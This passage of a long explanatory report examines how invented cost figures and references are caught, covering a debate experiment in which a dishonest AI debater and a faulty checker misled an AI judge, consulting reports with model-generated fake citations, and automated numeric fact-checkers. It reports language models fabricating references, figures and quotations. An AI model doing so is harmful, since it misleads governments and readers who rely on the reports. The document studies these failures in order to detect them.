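An experiment in 2026 found that letting a judge check a few of the debaters' claims can make its verdicts worse. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, and prepared 106 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Two instances of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds, one defending the right answer and the other the wrong one. The judge saw only the transcript, but could ask another instance of Llama 3.3 whether the description supported a particular claim. This checker could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

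| Wrong verdicts, by number of checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Judge with 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Each rate comes from 318 debates, except the 0 per cent, which comes from 39. For the larger judge, wrong verdicts rose from 6 with no checks to 28 with one and 30 with two, then fell to 17 with five. The perfect score with 20 checks is encouraging but weak evidence, because a judge with a true error rate of 7 per cent could still make no mistakes in 39 debates.

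The experimenter read the debates that the judges got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes. In about 60 per cent of the larger judge's cases, the checker marked a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater as false. One judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The checker replied "no" when it should have replied "not addressed", and the honest side lost credibility.

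The other cause accounted for about 80 per cent of the smaller judge's cases. The judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took this as proof that the debater's whole argument was right.

Both mistakes could easily happen with cost estimates. Suppose a debater correctly says that Behnke and colleagues estimated 120 hours per firm, but adds that industry accepted the estimate. A checker that finds nothing about industry's reaction might reject the whole statement, including the 120 hours. Or suppose the debater who invented the Nevada figure also says, correctly, that the California assessment covers 52,326 firms. A judge that confirms the number of firms may then accept the $11,340 Nevada figure too.

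The first cause is a fault in the checker itself, so a better checker might remove much of the harm. The fault also occurs outside this experiment. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic citation checker agreed with human reviewers on only 46 per cent of a sample, partly because it confused nonexistent citations with ones its databases did not cover.

The experiment was also limited to one family of fairly small models, and its judges knew less about their subject, a fictional world, than any real judge would. The larger judge was right 98 per cent of the time without any checks, so the dishonest side's arguments were probably easy to see through, and checking could do little to improve its accuracy. The results are a good reason to test a fact-checking step before relying on it, but they do not justify leaving figures unchecked.

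### What a verdict says about a single number

The debate experiments score a judge on whether it picks the right answer or side, not on whether it correctly assesses each number in the transcript. A judge could side with the debater who opposes the Nevada rules because it agrees that they duplicate existing law, without ever considering that debater's $11,340 figure. Likewise, a debater with a grounded figure can lose because the rest of their case is weak.

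Suppose each debate in a large set has one grounded figure on one side and one invented figure on the other, and the side with the grounded figure wins 55 per cent of the time. Then 55 per cent of the figures on winning sides are grounded, only slightly more than the 50 per cent across all the debates. That difference may disappear if the judging guide rewards specific statistics regardless of their source. Nobody seems to have measured the actual difference for cost figures.

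A verdict is better evidence about a number when the debate's outcome depends on that number and the judge can check it, as with a verified quotation or a repeated calculation. For any other figure, the judge would have to rule separately that it is supported by the cited source, contradicted by it, or unsupported. The judge should rule the $11,340 unsupported, whichever side wins, until someone produces a source or a calculation for it.

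## Model-written figures in government and consulting reports

Consulting firms have used language models to help write reports for governments, and some of those reports contained serious errors. In most proven cases, the errors are references to works that do not exist. The most prominent recent case about money is a staffing review for the city of Wellington, New Zealand. The review's figures were wrong, but nobody has shown that a model produced them.

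### The staffing review in Wellington

In August 2025 Matt Prosser, the new chief executive of Wellington City Council, commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to look for savings. The review cost NZ$435,000, and the council released it in November. According to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025), Deloitte compared the number of full-time employees per 1,000 households and concluded that the council had 330 too many. Removing them would cut the workforce by 18.5 per cent and save an average of $33.9 million.

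Those figures imply a workforce of about 1,784 and a saving of about $102,700 per job. RNZ's article does not give the period for the $33.9 million. If it is a yearly saving, it would come to about $102 million over three full years. But Deloitte estimated that the council could save at most $79 million in three years from staffing and better purchasing combined. Both figures could be right if the cuts took time to have their full effect.

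The Public Service Association, a union, immediately attacked the comparison. It said that Wellington provides services many other councils don't, such as social housing, and that an extra 22,000 people come into the city every day. A count of staff per household doesn't account for either. The union also pointed to fine print in which Deloitte warned that its assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on them for decisions. RNZ's headline included the 330 figure without that warning. In Inside Government's *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report* (2025), Prosser is also cautious, calling the review a "diagnostic snapshot" that the council still had to test.

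The council's tests found errors in Deloitte's work. Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, reports that the firm had double-counted current employees with vacant roles and used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes. A paper for a council meeting in August 2026 listed more errors. Deloitte had counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked, overstated staffing expenses by $21.5 million, and assumed that any role with "project" in its title was a duplicate. The paper called the assumptions behind the figure of 330 "inherently flawed" and gave 284 as a more accurate number, though this did not correct for other possible mistakes.

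The $21.5 million is an error in the cost of the whole workforce, while the $33.9 million is the expected saving from removing part of it, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong. A rough correction is to spread the error evenly over 1,784 employees. That comes to about $12,000 each, which would reduce the saving per job to about $90,700. Removing 284 jobs would then save about $26 million. This estimate assumes that Deloitte used the same inflated salaries to calculate the savings and that the disputed comparison between councils is valid.

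On 1 September 2026 the mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview that "large chunks" of the review were "written by AI", but he did not say which parts. When Wong asked for more, Little's office referred him to the council paper on the errors. Deloitte had said a week earlier that it uses AI tools "where appropriate", that a person must sign off any findings, and that it was satisfied with the review's conclusions. In that statement Deloitte neither confirmed nor denied that a model wrote parts of this review, so the mayor's claim remains an allegation.

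Even if the claim is true, it does not explain the errors. A model can write the text around figures that a person calculated in a spreadsheet, and people make mistakes like these without AI, as GAO found in its review of federal paperwork estimates. The 330 is also not an invented figure, because it has a data source and a method, however poor. The council could therefore correct some of the inputs from its own staffing records.

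### Reports with false references

Two other Deloitte reports, one for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador and one for the Australian government, offer better evidence of AI use. The evidence of false references is also strong for reports by EY Canada and KPMG, although neither firm has said that AI caused them. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* exposed the errors in the Newfoundland and Labrador report, and an outside researcher found those in the Australian report. GPTZero, which sells citation-checking software, investigated the EY Canada and KPMG reports.

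| Report | What was wrong with the references | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2025 | At least four papers that do not, or appear not to, exist | Admitted for some citations |
| Deloitte's review of welfare compliance for Australia, July 2025 | Non-existent papers and a made-up quotation from a court judgment | Admitted in a revised version |
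| EY Canada's report on fraud in loyalty programmes, late 2025 | 16 of 27 sources fabricated, misattributed or with broken links | Alleged by GPTZero |
| KPMG's report on customer experience, October 2025 | Only 5 of 45 citations accurate | Alleged by GPTZero |

The Newfoundland plan is meant to guide ten years of hiring in health care, and the province paid nearly C$1.6 million for it. Two of the false references support claims about costs. One is that paying staff to join or stay costs less than recruiting and training replacements. Deloitte supported this by citing a paper on the cost-effectiveness of a programme to keep nurses in rural areas. Martha MacLeod, one of the supposed authors, told The Independent that her team had never done such an analysis, "nor did we ever have the financial data to do it".

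The other claim is that hiring local people is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a named author of the paper cited for it, said the paper does not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people listed. Denials from named authors are much stronger evidence that a paper does not exist than a failed search, which might only mean that the paper is hard to find.

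In *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), Deloitte Canada says that it did not use AI to write the plan but "selectively used" it to support "a small number of research citations". The company promised to correct the citations and said that the findings would not change. In *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026), a health department spokesperson also defends the plan, saying that its main value is its model for forecasting staff needs, which the false citations did not affect.

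Both defences may be correct, because a forecast of how many nurses a province needs can rest on separate data, but they don't justify the claims about costs. Hiring local people may well be cheaper, but a paper that doesn't exist isn't evidence for that. If Deloitte can remove a paper without changing the claim it was cited for, the claim must rest on something else, and the reader needs to know what that is.

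CTV News' *NL government pledges strict review on AI use* reports that Radio-Canada had already found at least 15 citations of non-existent sources in the province's Education Accord, another major government report. The premier's office promised "human verification" of AI's work in government, and the province later changed its policy on disclosing AI in public procurement.

A resident complained about Deloitte to the body that oversees the province's accountants, which replied in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. Brake reports that the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with the regulator, rather than Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm. Readers who trust a figure because an accounting firm's name is on the cover may therefore be relying on professional standards that do not apply to it.

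In the Australian case, Deloitte disclosed in the revised report that it had used Azure OpenAI, a service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. It said the corrections did not affect the findings, and it refunded part of its fee. According to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, correspondence released later shows that the firm did not at first tell the department that generative AI was behind the errors, and then wrongly claimed to have done so. The Independent writes that Deloitte agreed to "partially refund the government US$290,000", which a reader could take as the size of the refund, but Paoli gives $290,000 as the price of the whole report.

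KPMG's report contained false claims about organisations as well as bad references. The Financial Times inquired about the report's examples of companies and public bodies using AI, according to International Accounting Bulletin. The bank UBS called the description of its systems "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways said the description of it was "not accurate", and Transport for London called the statement about it "misleading". KPMG took the report down while it reviewed how the document was produced.

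Most of KPMG's bad references were distorted versions of real ones. Going Concern's *KPMG redefines excellence in the age of AI* quotes GPTZero's second *Chasing the Hallucinations* investigation, which found that 5 of the 45 citations were accurate, 28 had paraphrased titles or fake details attached to a real source, and 12 were too vague or flawed to judge. It would therefore be wrong to say that KPMG invented 40 of its 45 sources. A patient reader may still be able to find the right document from a distorted reference, which is impossible when the source is invented.

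### How a false reference supports a figure

EY Canada's report is the best example of false references attached to a sum of money. In the executive summary, EY put the worldwide market for loyalty points, such as air miles, at $200 billion and said that customers leave 30 to 50 per cent of the points unused. Six pages later, it gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. The two statements are incompatible, because 30 to 50 per cent of $200 billion is only $60 billion to $100 billion.

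EY listed a Forbes article as its source for the size of the market and a McKinsey report for the unused points. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that neither exists under the title given. A real Forbes article from 2020 uses the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy", so the market figure may be a real claim with a false reference. GPTZero traced the figure for unused points to a post on Financial IT, a British financial technology website. The post appeared six months before EY's report, valued idle points at more than $200 billion a year, and cited the same non-existent McKinsey report.

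That sequence explains how an unsupported figure can gain authority without anyone adding evidence. A reader might have doubted the figure in the blog post but trusted it in EY's report, where a global accounting firm appeared to be quoting a global consulting firm. An article in the Canberra Times then referred to EY's report, and more than 60 Australian newspapers carried the article. GPTZero also found ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity citing the report in answers about loyalty fraud. A later writer could find the claim in several places and mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

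EY also misquoted real statistics. It wrote that fraud attacks on loyalty programmes had increased by 89 per cent since 2019, but elsewhere in the report it gave the same increase for only the year from 2018 to 2019. The second version comes from a fraud index by the security company Forter. A reader can correct this error by checking the index, but can't correct the McKinsey figure by checking a source.

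GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding errors, and its counts need some care. Its count of 16 bad sources out of 27, reported in Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*, includes broken links, which may once have led to real pages. Anyone can check the contradiction over the $200 billion without relying on GPTZero, by comparing two pages of the report. Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* says that EY withdrew the report and began reviewing how it came to publish it.

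Bayes' rule applies to references as it does to debaters' statements. Suppose, for illustration, that human writers give a specific reference for 80 per cent of supported claims and 10 per cent of unsupported ones. If a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being supported, seeing a reference raises that chance to 89 per cent. If a model generates a plausible reference for 80 per cent of both kinds of claim, the chance stays at 50 per cent. A reader who is used to the first situation will trust references far too much in the second. Opening the cited work restores most of a reference's value as evidence.

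False references have become common in research as well. A 2026 audit of 111 million references in scientific papers estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. The audit didn't measure invented figures, so it can't show how many cost estimates are invented. But it does make it likely that people looking for evidence on costs will come across false references in otherwise genuine papers.

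Invented references probably make up most of the proven cases because they are much easier to prove. A supposed author can deny having written a paper, and a journal can search its archive. Nobody can disprove a forecast of savings in the same way. Wellington's errors came to light because the council knew whom it employed and what it paid them. Few readers of a consulting report have that kind of information. The small number of proven cases involving money is therefore weak evidence that invented costs are rare.

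### What US law asks of an agency's cost figure

A US federal agency that bases a rule on a cost figure may have to defend the figure in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain the rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. An agency may estimate and use its judgement, but it has to explain how it did so.

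Federal appeals courts have applied this test to the calculations behind rules. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007), a court struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours because the Transportation Department's trucking regulator had not let the public comment on the method behind its crash-risk model and had not explained important parts of it. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the same court rejected a rule on shareholder voting, partly because the SEC had neither estimated certain costs nor adequately explained why it could not.

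These cases did not involve AI, but the reasoning applies to a figure from a language model. An agency that took "$11,340 per firm" from a chatbot would have no data or method to disclose. It could say that a model generated the number, but that would give a court no reason to think the number is right.

The protection has limits. Courts disregard errors that did not affect the outcome, so a rule based partly on a bad figure can stand if the agency had other sufficient reasons for the rule. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), the court said that a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can make a rule unreasonable if the agency relied on the analysis, but it upheld the rule. Someone also has to notice the flaw and sue. And the test applies to the agency's decision, so a consulting report that doesn't lead to one may never come before a judge.

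The White House budget office sets more detailed standards in Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on cost-benefit analysis. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that revision and restore the 2003 version. That version requires agencies to explain their data, methods and assumptions so that a qualified outsider can understand how they reached their results. The results must also be reproducible. For rules with yearly effects above $1 billion, the circular also asks for a formal analysis of uncertainty, with probabilities for the possible outcomes. An invented figure does not meet the requirements for transparency and reproducibility, even if it is plausible.

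The change of version also affects totals. The 2023 revision used a main discount rate of 2 per cent a year, while the 2003 version calls for results at both 3 and 7 per cent. These rates give different present values for a cost of $31 million at the end of each year for ten years, which is about the lowest yearly cost that Behnke and colleagues expected for California's risk assessments.

| Discount rate | Ten-year total |
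|---|---|
| None | $310 million |
| 2% | $278 million |
| 3% | $264 million |
| 7% | $218 million |

All four totals come from the same yearly cost. A model trained on analyses written under both versions could easily mix their rates, so a ten-year total is hard to interpret without a stated rate, even when the yearly cost is sound.

### Drafting rules with Gemini

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department planned to use Google's Gemini models to draft regulations. A presenter told staff at a demonstration that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that the rules needed only to be "good enough", not perfect or even very good. The department wanted to save time, since a model can generate in minutes a draft that might take staff months.

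A model can draft a proposed rule without estimating its costs. If economists calculate the hours, wages and number of firms, Gemini can describe the results without adding figures of its own. But a proposed rule normally contains a summary of its costs, and a model asked for a complete draft may fill in that summary even if no one has done the analysis. Li and Liu's fine-tuned model similarly added revenue figures to summaries of texts that had none.

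Under the plan, staff would have to review the drafts for errors. That is reasonable if they have the time and the underlying calculations. It works much less well if the main goal is to finish quickly, because a hurried reviewer has no obvious reason to question a precise number where one is expected. Bridget Dooling, a scholar of administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that a tool's ability to produce a lot of words does not make those words a high-quality government decision.

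In 2023, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, recommended that agencies disclose when they use algorithmic tools to review existing rules. If the results influence a new rule, it said, the agency should explain how. The recommendation drew on research by the law professor Catherine Sharkey.

The same advice would suit the drafting of new rules, but it is not enough for cost figures. A notice that "AI assisted with this document" does not distinguish a total that economists calculated from one that a model made up. Deloitte's revised Australian report disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, but readers could not tell from that alone which passages to distrust. A useful disclosure would identify the figures that came from a model and give the source or calculation behind each one. If an agency could not supply a source or calculation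 for a figure, it would know to remove that figure before publication.

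## Checking a figure against a source

Some figures should appear in a source where a reader can check them. A country's growth rate is in a statistical database, and a published cost estimate is in the document that first gave it. The reader also has to check what the number describes in the source, because a figure can match exactly and still be applied to the wrong thing.

### The steps of a check

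Suppose a briefing contains this made-up sentence: "California's privacy rules will cost businesses $207 million a year, according to Behnke and colleagues." A reader can check it in five steps.

1. Isolate the claim. Many sentences contain several figures, and each needs its own check. This one has a single figure and a single attribution.
2. Name the quantity, unit, date and population. Here they are the cost of the privacy rules, dollars per year, no stated date, and businesses in California.
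3. Open the cited source and look for the number. Another article that quotes the source is not enough. If the number is missing, the attribution is false and the reader has to look for the origin elsewhere.
4. Compare the values under a rounding rule chosen in advance.
5. Compare the quantity, unit, date and population with those in the source.

The briefing passes the fourth step, because $207 million is the economists' main estimate. It fails the fifth because that estimate covers only risk assessments, not all the rules, and only the first year. Someone who checked only the value would approve the sentence.

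The fourth step needs a rule because writers round most of the numbers they quote. A sensible rule is to require a minimum number of significant digits, round the source's value to the precision the writer used, and check that the two figures are equal. The three scenarios for risk assessments average $206.6 million, so "$207 million" passes and "$205 million" fails. "$210 million" passes if two significant digits are enough.

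Mismatched dates can lead a checker to the wrong verdict even when the right source is at hand. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking system that rejected the claim that 52 per cent of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. The system relied on a figure of 36 per cent for 2008, although its search had also found a more recent source that gave 52 per cent. The two figures don't conflict, because they are for different years.

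### Tracing a 17 per cent overhead

An opinion article in Fortune shows how much detail a figure can lose when it is repeated. In *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026) write that compliance adds about 17 per cent to the cost of AI systems, but they credit the figure only to "industry estimates". Both work on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons, and they want a federal law to replace the differing AI laws of US states.

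The number probably comes from a study of the likely costs of the AI Act, a law regulating AI across the European Union. The European Commission proposed the law and published the study in April 2021. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), a team from the think tank CEPS and the consulting firms ICF and Wavestone, wrote the study, titled *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. A headline from DataGuidance, a service that covers privacy and technology law, gave their estimate of compliance costs as 17 per cent of "total AI investment costs". The figure and subject match those in Richardson and Tanenblatt, but they give no reference, so the link is an inference.

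If the study is the source, the article lost several conditions.

| | Article of January 2026 | Study of April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | "Industry estimates" | A study for the European Commission |
| Law | AI laws of US states | The EU's proposed AI Act |
| Systems | AI systems in general | High-risk AI systems |
| Base | AI system expenses | AI investment costs |
| Type of figure | A present cost | A forecast for a law not yet in force |

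The restriction to high-risk systems affects the size of the figure most. If a company spent, hypothetically, a tenth of its AI budget on high-risk systems, a 17 per cent increase in that spending would raise its total AI spending by only 1.7 per cent.

The base of a percentage matters too. If compliance adds 17 per cent to other costs of $100, the total is $117, and compliance makes up 14.5 per cent of it. If compliance makes up 17 per cent of the total, it adds 20.5 per cent to the other costs. DataGuidance's headline could mean either, so a careful writer would take the definition from the study.

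People had argued over the same conditions in 2021. Mueller predicted in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, that the law would cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent. A Commission official told the technology news site Tech Monitor that these costs were "largely overstated" and that the proposal applied only to high-risk AI.

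Mueller also wrote that a small firm could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. In a published reply, CEPS (2021) said its study had given different numbers: €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (the internal procedures a firm uses to keep its products up to standard) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance comes to €401,400, so Mueller's figure is probably a rounded sum of the study's own numbers. But Mueller left out the condition that only a firm with no such system would pay the full amount.

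Commission staff and Mueller disagreed about how many AI companies already had a quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the staff left the cost of these systems out of their impact assessment on the grounds that most companies that make AI already had one. Mueller included the cost. A survey of firms could settle this dispute, but redoing the arithmetic can't.

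The 17 per cent in the Fortune article is a human misquotation, not a model's invention. Researchers estimated the figure in a study of a European proposal, and two named writers apparently applied it to the cost of complying with US state laws, with the wrong attribution. That cost might be close to 17 per cent, but the study is no evidence of it.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A computer can do part of this checking when the figures are in a database. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a method developed at the World Bank for cases such as a model stating that the Philippine economy grew by 6 per cent in 2024, when the Bank's official figure was 5.7 per cent. Models sometimes change numbers even when the correct data are in their input, so the check runs in the program that displays the answer, which the model cannot influence.

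The process starts with a search that returns data records. Each record contains an identifier, an indicator, an entity such as a country, a time, a value, a unit, and other details such as the dataset version. In Solatorio's demonstration, record 0328 gives Philippine GDP growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412 per cent.

The model then writes its answer, with instructions to enclose every number from the data in a tag containing the record's identifier. A separate program, the verifier, looks up that record and converts the displayed number to the record's unit. Let v be the displayed number and v* the value in the record. The verifier can apply four tests:

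- Exact match: v = v*
- Rounded match to d decimal places: round_d(v) = round_d(v*)
- Change of scale: v × s = v*, where s is an approved multiplier such as a thousand
- Tolerance: |v − v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v*|), provided the text includes a word such as "about"

Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a margin relative to the value. The organisation running the service chooses which tests to allow, and a number passes if it meets any of them. A verified number appears with a mark and details of its source. A number without a tag, which Solatorio calls "bare", appears without a mark. A number that fails appears with a warning.

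The choice of test decides whether the 6 per cent counts as an error. The table applies four possible rules to record 0328.

| Growth displayed | Exact match | One decimal place | Whole number | Within 1%, with "about" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69% | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 5.7% | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 6% | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 6.4% | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

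Requiring an exact match is too strict for ordinary writing. In the demonstration, the program put a warning next to the model's figure of 5.69 per cent, although it was correctly rounded. Rounding to whole numbers is too loose, because it would verify the 6 per cent. It would even verify 6.4 per cent, since the test rounds both the displayed number and the record to 6. Rounding only the record's value, to the precision of the displayed number, would stop 6.4 per cent from being verified. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish suitable rules with their data, such as one decimal place for economic growth.

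Solatorio proves several properties of the method:

- Every number with a verified mark matches a record under the chosen rule.
- Every number that the model tags and that matches its record receives the mark.
- A number with no tag, a non-existent record or a failed test never receives it.
- A model cannot forge the mark by writing a tick or the word "verified", because the display program works out the status for itself.

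Adding a test also never removes a mark, but replacing a rounding rule with a coarser one can. For example, 5.46 and 5.54 match when rounded to one decimal place, since both become 5.5, but not when rounded to whole numbers, since they become 5 and 6. The proofs are short because the properties follow almost directly from Solatorio's definition of the verifier. They are reliable but cover only whether a number matches a record.

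The proofs do not show that the model chose the right record. The verifier does not interpret the sentence around the number, so if a model wrote that Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7 per cent and attached the Philippine record, the number could still receive the verification mark. A reader could catch the mistake by looking at the source details. The proofs also do not show that the data are correct, as Solatorio acknowledges, so a wrong value in the database would produce a wrong answer that still passes verification.

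The method does not yet cover numbers that the model calculates from several records, and most cost totals are calculated by multiplying hours, wages and the number of firms. California's $354 million could receive a mark only if someone had stored that total as a record. The method also depends on the model tagging its numbers, and Solatorio does not report how often models do so.

*VeriFin* (2026) describes a system for checking answers about company finances. For a question about Apple's operating expenses in 2025, the system specifies the metric, period, unit, inputs and calculation, then checks the model's answer against evidence from the company's filings. The result is "verified", "violated" or "abstain". This comes closer to the full check because it compares the conditions as well as the value. A mistake in the specification could still lead the system to verify the wrong quantity.

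### How often automatic checkers make mistakes

Many figures appear in ordinary text, where a model has to work out whether a sentence agrees with its source. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes an annual fact-checking competition, reports that numerical claims remain harder for models to verify than other claims.

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, October 2026) reported how well current models verify numerical claims when someone has already found the right evidence. Aarnes and Setty used QuanTemp, which *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes as a collection of more than 15,000 claims from 45 fact-checking organisations. They also made true claims false by altering their numbers. For example, they changed a correct claim that US unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent in February 2020 to say "six percent".

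| Correct verdicts | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B, trained on altered claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 78.1% | 74.7% | 93.2% |
| False claims | 95.3% | 91.5% | 97.4% |
| True claims altered to be false | 74.0% | 73.9% | 97.7% |

GPT-5.4 Pro rejected more than one in five true claims, even with the correct evidence. It rejected 74.0 per cent of altered claims, but that figure understates its performance. In about a fifth of those claims, Aarnes and Setty had replaced the number with "#" symbols and labelled the result false, though a reader might call it incomplete. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected only 17 per cent of these, and leaving them out raises its score to about 87 per cent. Among altered claims that still contained a number, it did worst on those with values the researchers had made negative, rejecting 39 per cent, but the test had only 52 of those.

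As a rough example, suppose a report contains 100 figures, and 80 of them match their sources. At the 78 and 87 per cent rates, the checker would flag about 17 of the 20 wrong figures and miss 3, but it would also flag about 18 correct ones, so only about half of its warnings would be right. Such a checker is useful for deciding which sources to open first, but a person still has to check them.

Training on altered claims made a small model much better at this test and worse at a related one. The second test used pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an editor corrected a fact, so the number changed in the evidence, not in the claim. The trained model was right 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 91.0 per cent for the same model without the training. The trained model judged, for example, that "$24.9 million" supported the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million".

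Aarnes and Setty conclude that the model had learned to check whether two numbers were close, and ignored words such as "more than". This would be a serious fault in a checker for cost estimates, which often use "up to" or "at least". Training on both kinds of example brought accuracy to about 98 per cent on both tests. That is very good for a small model, but the first round of training also looked successful until the researchers tried a different kind of test.

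Checking a claim against a large database is harder still. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on about 1,000 claims. The databases had 4.6 million records on average, far too many for a model to read, so the models had to write queries and then decide whether the data supported the claim, contradicted it or could not settle it.

The best model, GPT-5-mini, was right 82.7 per cent of the time, and 17 of the 30 models scored below 55 per cent. Without access to the data, GPT-5-mini scored 36.7 per cent, close to the one third expected from guessing, so its success came from the databases. Like GPT-5.4 Pro, it was better at rejecting claims than at confirming them, and recognised 95 per cent of contradicted claims but only 75 per cent of supported ones. Theologitis and colleagues tested only smaller models, and the leading systems may well do better.

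The third verdict matters most for invented figures, because a database may have nothing to contradict them. GPT-5-mini failed to recognise 22 per cent of the claims the data could not settle, and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 32 per cent. Some open models had the opposite fault. Qwen3 reported missing evidence for about half of the claims the data could have settled. Either fault can mislead whoever relies on the checker. The judges in the fictional-world debates were misled when their checker confused "not addressed" with "no".

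### Evidence inside a debate

Several research teams have given debating models sources, so that they can check figures while they argue. In He and colleagues' system, two models argue for and against a claim using the same collection of evidence, and a third decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. The team tested the system on 500 claims from fact-checking organisations and compared it with other ways of using the same evidence.

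| Correct verdicts by GPT-4o | No evidence | Evidence from an automatic search | Evidence chosen by human fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 34.4% | 52.2% | 64.2% |
| Two models cooperating | 40.6% | 57.0% | 75.2% |
| Debate | 41.6% | 57.4% | 75.8% |

Evidence improved accuracy far more than debate did. Adding search results raised the accuracy of debate by 15.8 percentage points, and replacing them with evidence chosen by people added another 18.4. With the same evidence, debate was less than one point more accurate than cooperation. Someone building such a system to check cost figures would therefore gain more from improving the search than from adding debaters.

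He and colleagues then trained a small Llama model to judge the debates, which raised accuracy to 72.0 per cent with search results and 65.0 per cent without evidence. A judge without evidence can't check claims against a source, so its score must come partly from knowledge already in the model or from patterns in this set of claims. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a system has checked anything.

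Evidence adds less when a debate system is already fairly accurate. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) let teams of GPT-4o instances search Wikipedia while debating whether a claim was true. On 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes examined after GPT-4o's training data ended, accuracy rose from 74.1 to 77.9 per cent, or 17 more correct verdicts. On two older collections of news, it rose by 1.4 and 2.8 points. Evidence helped a single GPT-4o instance more on the Snopes claims, raising its accuracy from 60.0 to 69.4 per cent, but it still did worse than the debate.

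Other teams have measured the quality of the arguments instead of the verdicts. In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters access to web search. Its score for facts and logic rose from 0.448 to 0.573 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its score for style and presentation hardly changed. The factual half of the first score is the share of statements that another model could confirm through a web search. This measure favours a debater that uses web search, and the factual score correlated with human judgement at only 0.23.

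Competitive policy debate, an activity in American schools and universities, makes the strictest use of quotation. Debaters argue from "cards", each of which contains a long quotation, a full citation and a one-line summary of what the quotation is meant to prove. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that must support every substantive claim with one of more than 3 million cards. Five experienced coaches rated the accuracy of its arguments at 4.45 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for arguments written by people. Each of the three rounds compared only three arguments of each kind, so the difference is weak evidence.

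Cards, which put a one-line summary above a quoted passage, would make a cost figure much easier to check because an opponent could go straight to the quotation. The summary could still be wrong. For example, a card could accurately quote the $354 million for California's risk assessments, but its summary could present that figure as the yearly cost of all the privacy rules.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found in *When collaboration fails* that retrieval can also make flawed arguments seem more credible, even when the retrieved material is poor.

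Han and colleagues showed people false claims that a debate system with access to evidence had judged true. Those who saw only the claims identified 59.6 per cent of them as false, while those who also read the debate and its evidence identified 42.0 per cent. Adding a professional fact-check from Snopes to the debate raised this to 68.0 per cent, below the 81.2 per cent among people who read the fact-check without the debate. Each group had only 25 people, but the results are a good reason to open the sources cited in a transcript before accepting its verdict.

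## Checking an estimate that has no published source

A database may contain the wage and the number of firms used to estimate the cost of a rule that is not yet in force, but not the total. A reader therefore has to check the inputs and the arithmetic, and see how much the answer changes when the inputs or the question change. These checks can't prove a forecast right, but they can expose a groundless one and suggest how far off a reasonable one might be.

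### Getting the inputs and grounding each one

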